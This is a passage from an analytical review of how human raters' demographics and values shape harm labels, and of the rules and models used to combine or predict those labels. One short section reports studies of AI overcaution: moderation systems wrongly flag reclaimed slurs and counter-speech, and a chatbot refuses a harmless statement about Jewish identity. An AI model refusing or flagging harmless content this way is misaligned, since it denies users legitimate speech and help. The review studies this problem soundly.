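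In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) chose raters to match the subject of the comments. They recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither, all in the United States and aged 18 to 35. Each pool rated the same comments, many of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated those comments. Candidates first had to answer at least 75% of a set of test questions correctly, which could have screened out people with unusual views. To limit this, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of the test.

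In 2021, Deepak Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 raters label more than 100,000 social media comments. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a comment toxic, as were people who had been harassed themselves. But as Homan and colleagues note, people who often saw *others* targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic. They may have got used to it. A panel of experienced internet users would then differ from a panel of people who had been targets, even if both had the same mix of age, race and gender. Most comments had only five raters, so the data can show average differences between such groups but not how they differ on a particular comment.

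The lynching conversation comes from *DICES Dataset*, for which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) made the opposite choice. They recruited 123 Americans from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, and had all of them rate the same 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This filter removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. The numbers are too small to prove that the filter was unfair, but they show why a developer should check whom a quality filter removes. In a second set of 990 conversations, 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India rated each conversation.

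A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts write the guidelines for Google's raters, so they may have been applying a policy while the crowd gave its own reactions. A developer who replaces a diverse crowd with experts may therefore change what the labels measure.

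*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments, and every comment had at least three raters from each of eight regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that includes China and Japan. The regional differences were smaller, but did not disappear, among the half of raters who were given a definition of extremely offensive language.

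Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in these ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. Davani and colleagues then measured the raters' moral values and found that people who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher ratings. They concluded that personal values matter more than national ones, but the estimated effect of a country's average concern about harm was larger (0.27 points, against 0.14 for an individual's difference from that average). The country effect wasn't statistically significant, but 21 countries are too few to estimate it well, so the conclusion is not secure. All raters also had to be fluent in English, so the study may have missed the people in each country whose views were furthest from those of English speakers elsewhere.

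### How large the differences are

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how large these differences are. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images made from adversarial prompts. The 637 raters were spread evenly across 30 groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Each person rated about 50 images, and most groups supplied about one rater per image.

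The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave an image a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. These gaps are about as small as the one between women and men in research on workplace harassment. When raters were asked how harmful *others* would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for women and men and 0.53 for Black and white raters. A developer who wants to learn how groups differ should therefore ask people for their own reactions.

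Small differences between groups can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary five-person panels and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each had 24 to 28 such images, or about 5–6% of the 450 images that might show bias. The proportion would be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

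Outsiders sometimes see more harm in a post than members of the group it mentions. For each of 6,822 posts, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) asked three members of the group mentioned and three outsiders whether the post would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and when they did, it was usually the outsiders who called the post toxic. Outsiders overestimated harm most often in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. In posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw than overestimated it.

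Chance alone could explain much of that 27.5%. If every rater on both sides had a one-in-four probability of calling a post toxic, the majority votes of two three-person panels would still differ 26% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because chance would not make outsiders stricter than group members for some groups and more lenient for another. A developer who adds target-group raters to catch more harm may find that these raters mostly remove false alarms.

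Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of raters' disagreement about a given text is associated with their demographic groups. They used the first DICES studies, the comments that Davani and colleagues collected and a third dataset, POPQUORN. No single characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, explained more than 6.2% of the variation, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two raters from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

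Such percentages make group differences sound more trivial than they are. If raters split evenly on a text, a 13-point gap between two equal-sized groups (say 43.5% and 56.5%) accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in ratings. Even the 34-point gap over the lynching conversation would account for only about 12%. Either gap is enough to put the two groups' majorities on opposite sides.

Wang and colleagues also explain why researchers can detect a group difference that is useless for guessing one person's answer. Averaging the answers of *n* people reduces the variance due to individual quirks from σ² to σ²/*n*, because the quirks partly cancel, but it doesn't shrink the group difference. The difference may therefore be clear among 100 raters even though individual variation hides it in a single rater.

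Averaging over texts, on the other hand, can hide a real difference. Suppose immigrants object more than other readers to "They should go back where they came from", while the other readers object more to a comment calling all locals racist. Averaged over both comments, the two groups would look equally strict. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) therefore measures how divided raters are on each comment before combining the results. Its estimates improved little beyond about 20 raters per comment, though only DICES had enough raters to test this properly. Those 20 include raters from all groups, so if 10% belong to the target group, only two of the 20 will be members, and the method needs at least three.

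Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report significant links between disagreement and race in three of four datasets, and between disagreement and gender in two. Their score is hard to interpret because, according to its formula, a positive value means that a group's members are unusually divided among themselves, but they interpret it as disagreement with other groups. The results are evidence that race and gender matter, but they don't show who disagrees with whom.

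Other characteristics may predict ratings better than demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for rater characteristics whose link with toxicity ratings held in three separate splits of the data. The only two that passed this test were whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should be removed. These opinions are almost the same judgment as the toxicity rating, so they predict it without explaining why people differ. Having been a target of toxic comments did not pass the test on its own.

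| Study | Raters | Texts or images | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annotators with Attitudes*, first study | 641 | 15 | 641 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 | More than 100,000 | Usually 5 |
| Aroyo and colleagues, smaller set | 104 | 350 | 104 |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 | 4,554 | At least 24 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 | 1,000 | About 32 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 828 | 6,822 | 6 |

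A developer can't afford 100 raters for every item in a training set, but doesn't need them. Having many raters from each group label a few hundred texts will show which subjects people disagree about. The developer can then spend most of the remaining budget on those subjects and use smaller panels for the rest.

### Disagreement inside a community

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the target group's ratings as the gold standard, but a later study makes that recommendation harder to follow. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. They collected 100 posts containing each of three slurs, one for Black people, one for LGBTQ+ people and one for women. Six to nine members of the relevant community rated each post.

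The raters judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first if its author belongs to the community and then if the author is an outsider. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 for authors inside the community. For outsiders, it was 0.24 and 0.25 for the slurs against LGBTQ+ people and women, but −0.06 for the slur against Black people. Alpha can be very low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because there is then little variation for raters to agree about, so the negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that Black raters were deeply divided about outsiders using the word.

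Some disagreement came from missing information. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave opposite answers about how the post used the slur. Other disagreements reflected the raters' histories. In interviews, people described learning about a slur in different countries, hearing it first as an insult and only later as a friendly word, or never becoming comfortable with it.

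Six to nine people can't establish what Black people or women in general think, and Chance and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also recruited through groups for people who work in AI, which narrows the sample further. But even a small sample can show that members of a group disagree, and if a handful of people with similar careers disagree this much, a larger and more varied panel will too.

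A group's judgment is therefore better understood as a spread of answers than as a verdict. Sixteen of 23 Black raters called the lynching reply unsafe, so reporting that Black people find it unsafe leaves out the other seven. The spread is still informative, since one group can be stricter than another on average even though its own members disagree. A developer should record the share of members who objected and how many people that share is based on. If six people from a community split four to two, the developer has no single answer to defer to.

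The *Ellison* court's reasonable woman standard let a judge weigh the reasons behind a reaction, but rating scales don't record those reasons. Rastogi and colleagues let raters explain their ratings and collected 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings. If seven in ten raters object to an image, these comments can show whether the seven share a reason that the other three overlooked.

### Who counts as a member

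To compare groups, a researcher first has to define them. For the comment about going back, "immigrants" could include naturalised citizens who arrived as babies, or the citizen children of immigrants, who hear the same comment. Including only recent arrivals would leave out people the comment may hurt, while a broader definition would add people who have never had reason to fear deportation.

Goyal and colleagues chose "African American" rather than "Black" because they wanted people likely to speak African American English. To keep their rater pools from overlapping, they also had to put each rater who was both African American and LGBTQ into only one pool. The slur study counted one of its participants, who is trans, as a member of the community, but that person did not feel entitled to reclaim the anti-gay slur because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans.

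When too few raters belong to a group, researchers have to use cruder categories. Homan and colleagues' ten Indigenous raters included people as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Another category, "Other", combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with one who chose "other" and two who gave no answer. In their model, this group was an estimated 2.6 times as likely as white raters to withhold a label of "safe", but the category is too mixed to show whose view that represents. Rastogi and colleagues included only men and women because they could not recruit enough nonbinary people for each of their groups.

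In nearly all this research, people report their own identity. Having a company decide who is Black or gay would be intrusive and unreliable. But self-reports can be incomplete, and 44 of Homan and colleagues' 252 raters did not give a race or ethnicity. A well-paid task open to only one group also gives other people a reason to falsely claim membership. Recruiters can reduce false claims by asking about identity in a general profile before advertising the task, so that candidates don't know which answer will qualify them.

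Identity data can also expose raters. In a small pool, a rater's age group, race, gender and education may be enough to identify them, and the same file contains their opinions on race and sex. Homan and colleagues merged the Middle Eastern and North African raters into "Other" to protect their anonymity, so their views can't be studied separately. Davani and colleagues did not set recruitment targets for nonbinary people because revealing that identity is unsafe in many of the countries they studied. A developer can publish individual ratings with broad categories and keep the finer ones private, but then outsiders can't check claims about the smallest groups.

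### The cost to raters

People who rate harmful text about their own group spend working hours reading abuse of people like themselves. In the smaller DICES set, raters read conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They took a median of two minutes per conversation, or nearly 12 hours for 350 conversations. Rastogi and colleagues made the work easier to bear by giving each rater only about 50 images, showing the prompt first, and keeping the image hidden until the rater chose to view or skip it.

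They also paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. For 637 raters, that comes to roughly $14,300, or $14 per image, before any fees. Chance and colleagues paid $45 for rating 100 posts, with up to seven questions about each. Aroyo and colleagues' raters were contractors who received at least a living wage, but the researchers did not disclose the amount. Paying target-group raters the ordinary rate for labelling harmless images would ignore both how unpleasant the work is and the knowledge the developer recruited them for.

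Better pay doesn't keep every rater. Of the 54 people who volunteered for the slur study, only 21 finished. Some never replied to an email, but others may have left because they found the posts too painful. If so, the people most hurt by a slur are missing from the data about how much it hurts. The judge in the Florida shipyard case warned of a similar effect among the women who stay in an abusive workplace. Letting raters skip items is humane but can bias the results in the same way. Developers should count skipped items and dropouts separately for each group, and ask those willing to answer why they stopped.

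## Turning many ratings into one label

Suppose twenty people judge whether the comment "They should go back where they came from" is harmful. Four of them are immigrants, the group the comment targets. Three of those four call it harmful, as do four of the other sixteen. A developer who keeps all twenty answers still has to decide what a filter should learn from them, and the common aggregation rules give different results.

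### Six rules for one comment

The label yᵢ is 1 if rater i calls the comment harmful and 0 if not. The number of raters is n, and the number of groups is G. The share of all raters who call the comment harmful is p, the share within group g is p_g, and the share within the target group is p_T. The cut-off in this table is one half.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful if p > 1/2 | 7 of 20 | Harmless |
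| Mean score | p = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n | 0.35 | Harmless |
| Group-balanced mean | (p₁ + … + p_G) / G | (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.50 | Tie |
| Target group only | p_T | 3/4 = 0.75 | Harmful |
| Any-group veto | Harmful if the largest p_g > 1/2 | 0.75 | Harmful |
| Soft label | (p, 1 − p) | (0.35, 0.65) | None without a cut-off |

The developer could justify either label from the same twenty answers with a reasonable formula. The group-balanced mean is exactly half, so the comment passes if the cut-off is "more than half" and is flagged if it is "half or more".

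On a yes-or-no question, the mean score and the soft label give the same information, but on a longer scale they differ. Four ratings of 3 out of 5 have the same mean as two 1s and two 5s, and only the soft label shows that the second group of raters disagreed.

A soft label also changes what a classifier learns. If the classifier gives the comment a probability q of being harmful, the training procedure penalises it by

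loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q = p. The soft label therefore pulls the classifier towards 0.35 for the immigration comment, while the majority label pulls it towards 0. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that such single labels force models into false confidence about ambiguous cases. A developer can get the same result on average with ordinary labels, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains, by drawing one label at random from the raters' answers on each pass through the data.

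The group-balanced mean gives each immigrant as much weight as four of the other raters, but only because the developer treated the other sixteen as one group. If the developer had split them into four groups of four, the balanced mean would be 0.35, the same as the pooled share. Groups also don't have to be demographic. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree and takes one label from each cluster.

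Survey researchers use weights for another purpose, to make a sample resemble a population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this to raters. Each answer gets the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Immigrants are 20% of this panel. If they are 10% of the site's users, weighting the panel to match means each immigrant's answer counts for 0.5 and everyone else's for 1.125, and the harmful share falls to 30%. Making a panel representative can therefore reduce a minority's influence, whereas balancing the groups increases it.

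Eckman and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters, half of them strict and half lenient. When there were too few strict raters, copying their answers brought a classifier's probabilities for offensive language back into line with the population, but barely changed the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers. For hate speech, which was rarer, the method helped only on tweets that the raters disagreed about.

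With two groups, the any-group veto gives much the same result as asking the target group alone, but with many small groups it produces false alarms. If every rater in five groups of four has a 25% chance of objecting, at least one group will contain three or more objectors 23% of the time, even though no group is stricter than another. A majority of all twenty raters would object only about 0.4% of the time.

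*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that each group of raters seems to follow, and adds the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. This is close to a veto, because the added rules can only make a text look more unsafe. The method therefore cannot use a minority group's knowledge that a text is harmless, which is often what target-group raters contribute.

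### What four raters can show

The immigrants' 75% may be the most relevant figure in the example, but it comes from four people. The textbook 95% interval for a share, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 33% to an impossible 117%. The Wilson interval, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare how often guardrail models flag different groups, stays within bounds:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

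If three out of four immigrant raters object to a comment, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all immigrants who would object runs from about 30% to 95%, so most immigrants might not mind the comment, or nearly all of them might find it harmful. If 30 out of 40 had objected, the interval would be 60% to 86%, and the developer could be fairly confident that most immigrants object. Both intervals assume that the raters are a random sample of immigrants, but volunteers on a labelling platform are not.

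The same weakness would appear if one of the three immigrants changed their mind. The target-group share would fall by 25 points, the balanced mean by 12.5 and the pooled share by 5. The target-group share would then be exactly half, so a "more than half" rule would change the label to harmless. The more weight a rule gives to a small group, the more its result depends on which few members the developer happened to recruit.

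### The case for majority vote

Majority vote is easy to explain and to predict. A site can tell a commenter that eleven of twenty raters objected to their comment, and the commenter can check the result without knowing statistics. The developer also doesn't have to ask raters about their race or immigration status, or decide which groups count.

Majority voting also works well when a question has a right answer. If each rater independently finds that answer 80% of the time, a majority vote among five raters will be right 94% of the time, and among eleven, 99%. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used a majority vote among three raters to label harmful posts about US elections, on the grounds that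 the method is simple and gives good labels if the raters are reasonably reliable.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) places this reasoning among voting theory's methods for recovering a fact from imperfect witnesses. If the raters disagree about values, there may be no fact to recover. A majority vote then settles the dispute, as an election does, without showing that the minority was wrong.

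Majority vote limits the damage that a few careless or dishonest raters can do. Four people would have to change their answers to reverse the majority label on the immigration comment. Under the target-group rule, two people who falsely claimed to be immigrants and answered "harmless" could reverse the label, because only three of the six self-described immigrants would then object. Majority vote on a yes-or-no question also gives raters no reason to exaggerate. With a mean score, a rater who thinks a comment deserves 3 out of 5 can answer 5 to pull the average up.

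Majority vote gives less protection against bad raters as their number grows. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) scrambled the answers of up to half the raters in one dataset. Every method worked adequately with a few bad raters, but more elaborate methods outperformed majority vote by a wider margin as more raters were scrambled. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority vote performed much worse when up to 40% of simulated raters were adversarial. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979 and estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of answers, had the lowest error.

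*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true answer for each group and judges raters against their own group's answer, to avoid penalising honest raters in a minority. In simulations where 20% of raters belonged to a minority, its estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumed one true answer for everyone.

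The improvement required enough minority raters. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five ratings per text were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. At 10%, it took more than fifteen. On real ratings of offensiveness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels were not significantly better than those trained on majority labels. Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions in those data varied more from person to person than from group to group.

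Majority labels can even help a model reflect disagreement. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted four small open models to consider several perspectives on a text. On three English datasets of hateful, offensive and abusive language, the models came closest to the raters' actual split when the prompt asked for a single label. Asking for a soft label worked better when models judged sexism in Arabic or irony in Italian without seeing examples. These results concern prompts, so they don't settle which labels to use for training.

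### The raters who lose the vote

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each rater agreed with the majority. It covered eight tasks, such as recognising hate speech or anger, from three datasets that included individual answers. For disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters. It was also below 0.3 for about a third of the nearly 1,500 raters who judged whether a text was positive or negative.

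Only the positive-or-negative dataset had enough information to compare social groups. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but the researchers found no significant difference by gender or politics. The racial gap was small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore had better evidence that majority labels fit some individuals badly than that they fit whole groups badly. They recommended releasing every rater's answers, adding demographic information where this is safe, and documenting how the raters were recruited and assigned.

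Having the individual answers does not guarantee that a model will learn from them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, where three raters labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were boundary cases, in which all three raters saw some harm but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

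Muhumuza and colleagues think these raters understood the posts the same way but had different thresholds for hate. HateXplain allows a partial check, because raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who gave a boundary case different labels, 58.2% shared at least half of all the words that either had highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, although three raters per post are too few to rule out carelessness.

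The boundary between hate speech and offensive posts matters less for a filter that removes both. The important disputes for that filter are the other 545, in which at least one rater called the post normal. Raters disagreed most often about posts labelled "offensive" (68%, compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal"), partly because "offensive" is the middle category and raters can depart from it in either direction.

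The researchers then trained three classifiers from BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged them for its prediction.

| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
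| Gap between the two, in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary cases | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts, and modelling each rater reduced it. On boundary cases alone, the accuracy gap relative to agreed posts grew from 20.6 points with majority labels to 27.3. The one clear benefit was that the classifier had lower confidence in its wrong answers, which would help a developer who sends uncertain cases to a person.

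These results are weaker evidence against rater-level models than they look. Averaging 106 outputs is another way of combining votes, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide minority views the model has learned. Accuracy is also measured against the majority label, so a classifier that predicted the outvoted rater's answer would score lower. The study does show that a developer cannot expect better results on disputed posts just from keeping individual answers through training and averaging at the end. Muhumuza and colleagues would rather change the labelling itself, by using a graded scale of harm and raters from the communities concerned.

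### A two-part rule

All six rules count objections without asking whether they are justified. The test in *Harris* does ask, since a complainant must have found the workplace abusive and a reasonable person must agree. A developer can build a labelling rule on the same plan:

harmful = (a target-group rater objects) AND (reviewers find the objection reasonable)

The immigration comment meets the objection requirement because three immigrants called it harmful, so its label now depends on whether the reviewers accept any of their reasons. Suppose one explains that strangers have shouted these words at her children, and another objects only because he dislikes the newspaper. The reviewers could accept her reason and reject his, and the comment would count as harmful. Because one good reason is enough, the label no longer depends on whether the true share of immigrants who object is nearer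 30% or 95%.

If no immigrant objected, the comment would pass even if all sixteen other raters called it harmful. This rule guards against outsiders who imagine offence on a group's behalf, but a comment could also pass because the panel happened to include no immigrant who would object. If one immigrant in five would object, a panel with four immigrants would include none of those objectors 41% of the time. With ten immigrants, the figure would be 11%.

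The choice of reviewers can undo the rule. If a majority of the original twenty decides what is reasonable, the comment is labelled harmless again, and the immigrants' objections count only when outsiders endorse them. If the four immigrants decide by majority, the developer is back to the target-group rule. Professional moderators know the policy, but they don't always agree either. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a study in which two moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. A language model would be cheaper, but Munir and colleagues report research in which automated evaluators favoured the viewpoint of decision-makers over that of the people affected.

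A small panel of new people, some of them immigrants, would be better. They would read the thread and the objectors' reasons, discuss them, and write down why they accepted or rejected each reason. Munir and colleagues describe research on hate speech in conflict zones, where raters disagreed on up to 71% of cases and discussion among local experts brought out context missing from the labels alone. The panel would also need a stated threshold.

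This is too slow for a large training set. Chen and Zhang paid $1.50 per careful judgment, so five reviewers would cost $7.50 per comment at that rate. A developer could afford that for a test set, or for a few thousand disputed comments that then serve as precedents for the rest.

### The cost of each mistake

A cut-off of one half treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer who disagrees can flag a comment when

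p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is now the probability of harm. This is the same as flagging it when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, considers a case where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The developer lowers the cut-off to 1/6, or about 0.167, without changing the viewpoint. The immigration comment, with p = 0.35, is then flagged, although thirteen of twenty raters called it harmless. Any ratio above about 1.9 would have the same effect.

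The formula needs a probability, and a share of raters is not always one. Yadav points out that an even split among raters over values doesn't mean the filter has a 50% chance of making an objective mistake. The developer first has to say what event p refers to. If it is "an immigrant who reads this will find it harmful", the immigrants' 75% roughly estimates p, and the pooled 35% estimates something else. Uncertainty about the 75% may not affect the decision. At a cost ratio of five to one, the whole interval from 30% to 95% lies above the cut-off, so the developer can flag the comment without recruiting more immigrants. At equal costs, the interval includes the cut-off, and it would be worth paying for more raters.

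Yadav adds the option of human review at a fixed cost. With a miss costing 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, the expected costs for the immigration comment are:

| Probability of harm | Leave it up | Remove it | Send it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (all raters) | 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 (immigrants) | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The comment goes to a reviewer if the developer uses the pooled figure and is removed if the developer uses the immigrants' figure. At these prices, review is worthwhile only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. When raters split evenly on a comment, review is therefore no better than removal, even though these are the comments people disagree about most. A developer who wants people to settle disputes over values has to choose comments for review because people disagree about them, and accept the expense.

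Missing a hateful comment harms the people who read it, especially the immigrants in the thread, while a false alarm harms the comment's author, who may also be an immigrant. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate. An immigrant who quotes "go back where you came from" to answer it could have the reply removed while a more politely worded version of the insult stays up.

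*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of these errors came from the labels. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its thirteen false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

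Chatbots make the same kind of mistake when they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, an older open model, which replied to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" that it would not say anything discriminatory. A developer who gives extra weight to misses to protect a group should therefore also ask its members how false alarms harm them. They may want a low cut-off for threats and a much higher one for slurs they use among themselves.

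## Predicting the judgments of particular groups and people

An aggregation rule can only combine answers raters have already given. A filter on a busy site mostly handles comments no rater has read, so it has to predict immigrants' objections if they are to count.

A classifier that sees only the text can't do this, even if the developer trains it on every rater's separate answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) write the usual training loss for such data as

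loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, ŷᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on text i, and ŷᵢⱼ is the model's prediction of it. The sum covers only the raters who labelled each text. The penalty ℓ is usually squared error for ratings and cross-entropy for categories. Without information about the rater, the model has to predict the same number for everybody, so training moves that number towards the panel's average, which was 0.35 for "They should go back where they came from". The shares who objected were 0.75 of immigrants and 0.25 of everyone else, and the model can match them only if it is given information about the rater. The designs below differ mainly in what information they provide.

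### One output per rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) takes the simplest approach, which is to give each rater a separate output. A shared language model, BERT, takes only the text as input and turns it into a list of 768 numbers. A small layer for each rater then turns that list into the rater's predicted yes or no. The shared model is trained on everyone's labels, and each small layer is trained on one rater's. The loss for a text adds up the errors on whichever labels exist for it.

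They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, at least three per post. To compare the model with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, they took the majority of its 18 predicted answers. The majority answer scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that combines how many hateful posts a classifier catches with how many of its flags are right. The ordinary classifier scored 57.3. Eighteen separate classifiers, one per rater, scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train one.

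The predicted answers also show where raters are likely to disagree. If a share p of them are "hateful", their variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average variance was 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not, so a developer could send high-variance posts to a person for review.

One of the Gab posts read "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap." Two of the three raters who labelled it called it hateful, but the model predicted that only a third of all 18 raters would, so it classified the post as not hateful. This counts as an error against the majority label. But the other 15 raters never labelled the post, so the prediction for the whole panel could still have been right.

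A model with one output per rater needs many labels from each rater. On a dataset of emotions with 82 raters, it beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. When the 29 raters who had labelled the fewest texts were removed, it beat the classifier on four. Averaging the raters' outputs also did worse than majority labels on disputed HateXplain posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* reduces the problem by training one output for each cluster of raters who tend to agree. This outperformed both majority labels and individual outputs. Neither version can predict what an immigrant outside the panel would think, because the model is given no description of any person.

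### Predicting the target group's rating

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) gave a model a written description of each rater. The model takes a sentence about the rater's experiences and opinions online, a sentence about the rater's demographics, and the comment. It predicts that person's rating, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and is trained to minimize the squared error on each individual rating. A second model lists the groups that the comment targets, and the system then predicts the ratings of raters who belong to those groups.

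They argued for singling out the target group because its members would be the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. They compared the system with a model given only the text, using a large set of toxicity ratings collected by Deepak Kumar and colleagues. For raters in the target group, the system reduced the average error on individual ratings from 0.89 to 0.73 points and the error on the group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. It was also better at predicting how much the group's members disagreed with each other.

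The system can fail before it predicts any rating, by misidentifying the groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the second model named exactly the right groups for 58% and partly matched them for 81%. The raters' profiles included race, gender, sexuality, politics and the importance of religion, but not immigration status, so for the comment about going back, the system could correctly name immigrants as the target and then find no immigrant raters. The size of its prediction errors also varied between groups of raters. Transgender raters were among the groups with the largest errors, above 1.24 points, while the error for conservative raters was below 0.66.

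Developers may not need such detailed profiles. A version that used only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem was about as accurate as one that used full demographics. This protects privacy, although that opinion overlaps with the rating it is meant to predict. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find comments on which the target group probably disagrees with the majority, then sending those comments to people.

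### A simulated jury

A year earlier, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had let the operator choose the group. Its model represents the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers, and combines them with methods from recommender systems, which predict how much a particular viewer will like a film. It predicts the rating each person in the dataset would give. Xu and Jurgens put it in a family of models trained with the per-rating loss above.

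The operator then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with new draws and reports the median of the averages. The operator can see each juror's predicted rating and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

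The number of jury seats given to each group can decide the outcome. If 75% of immigrants and 25% of other people object to a comment, then on average 37.5% of a twelve-person jury with three immigrants would object. The share rises to 50% with six immigrants and 62.5% with nine.

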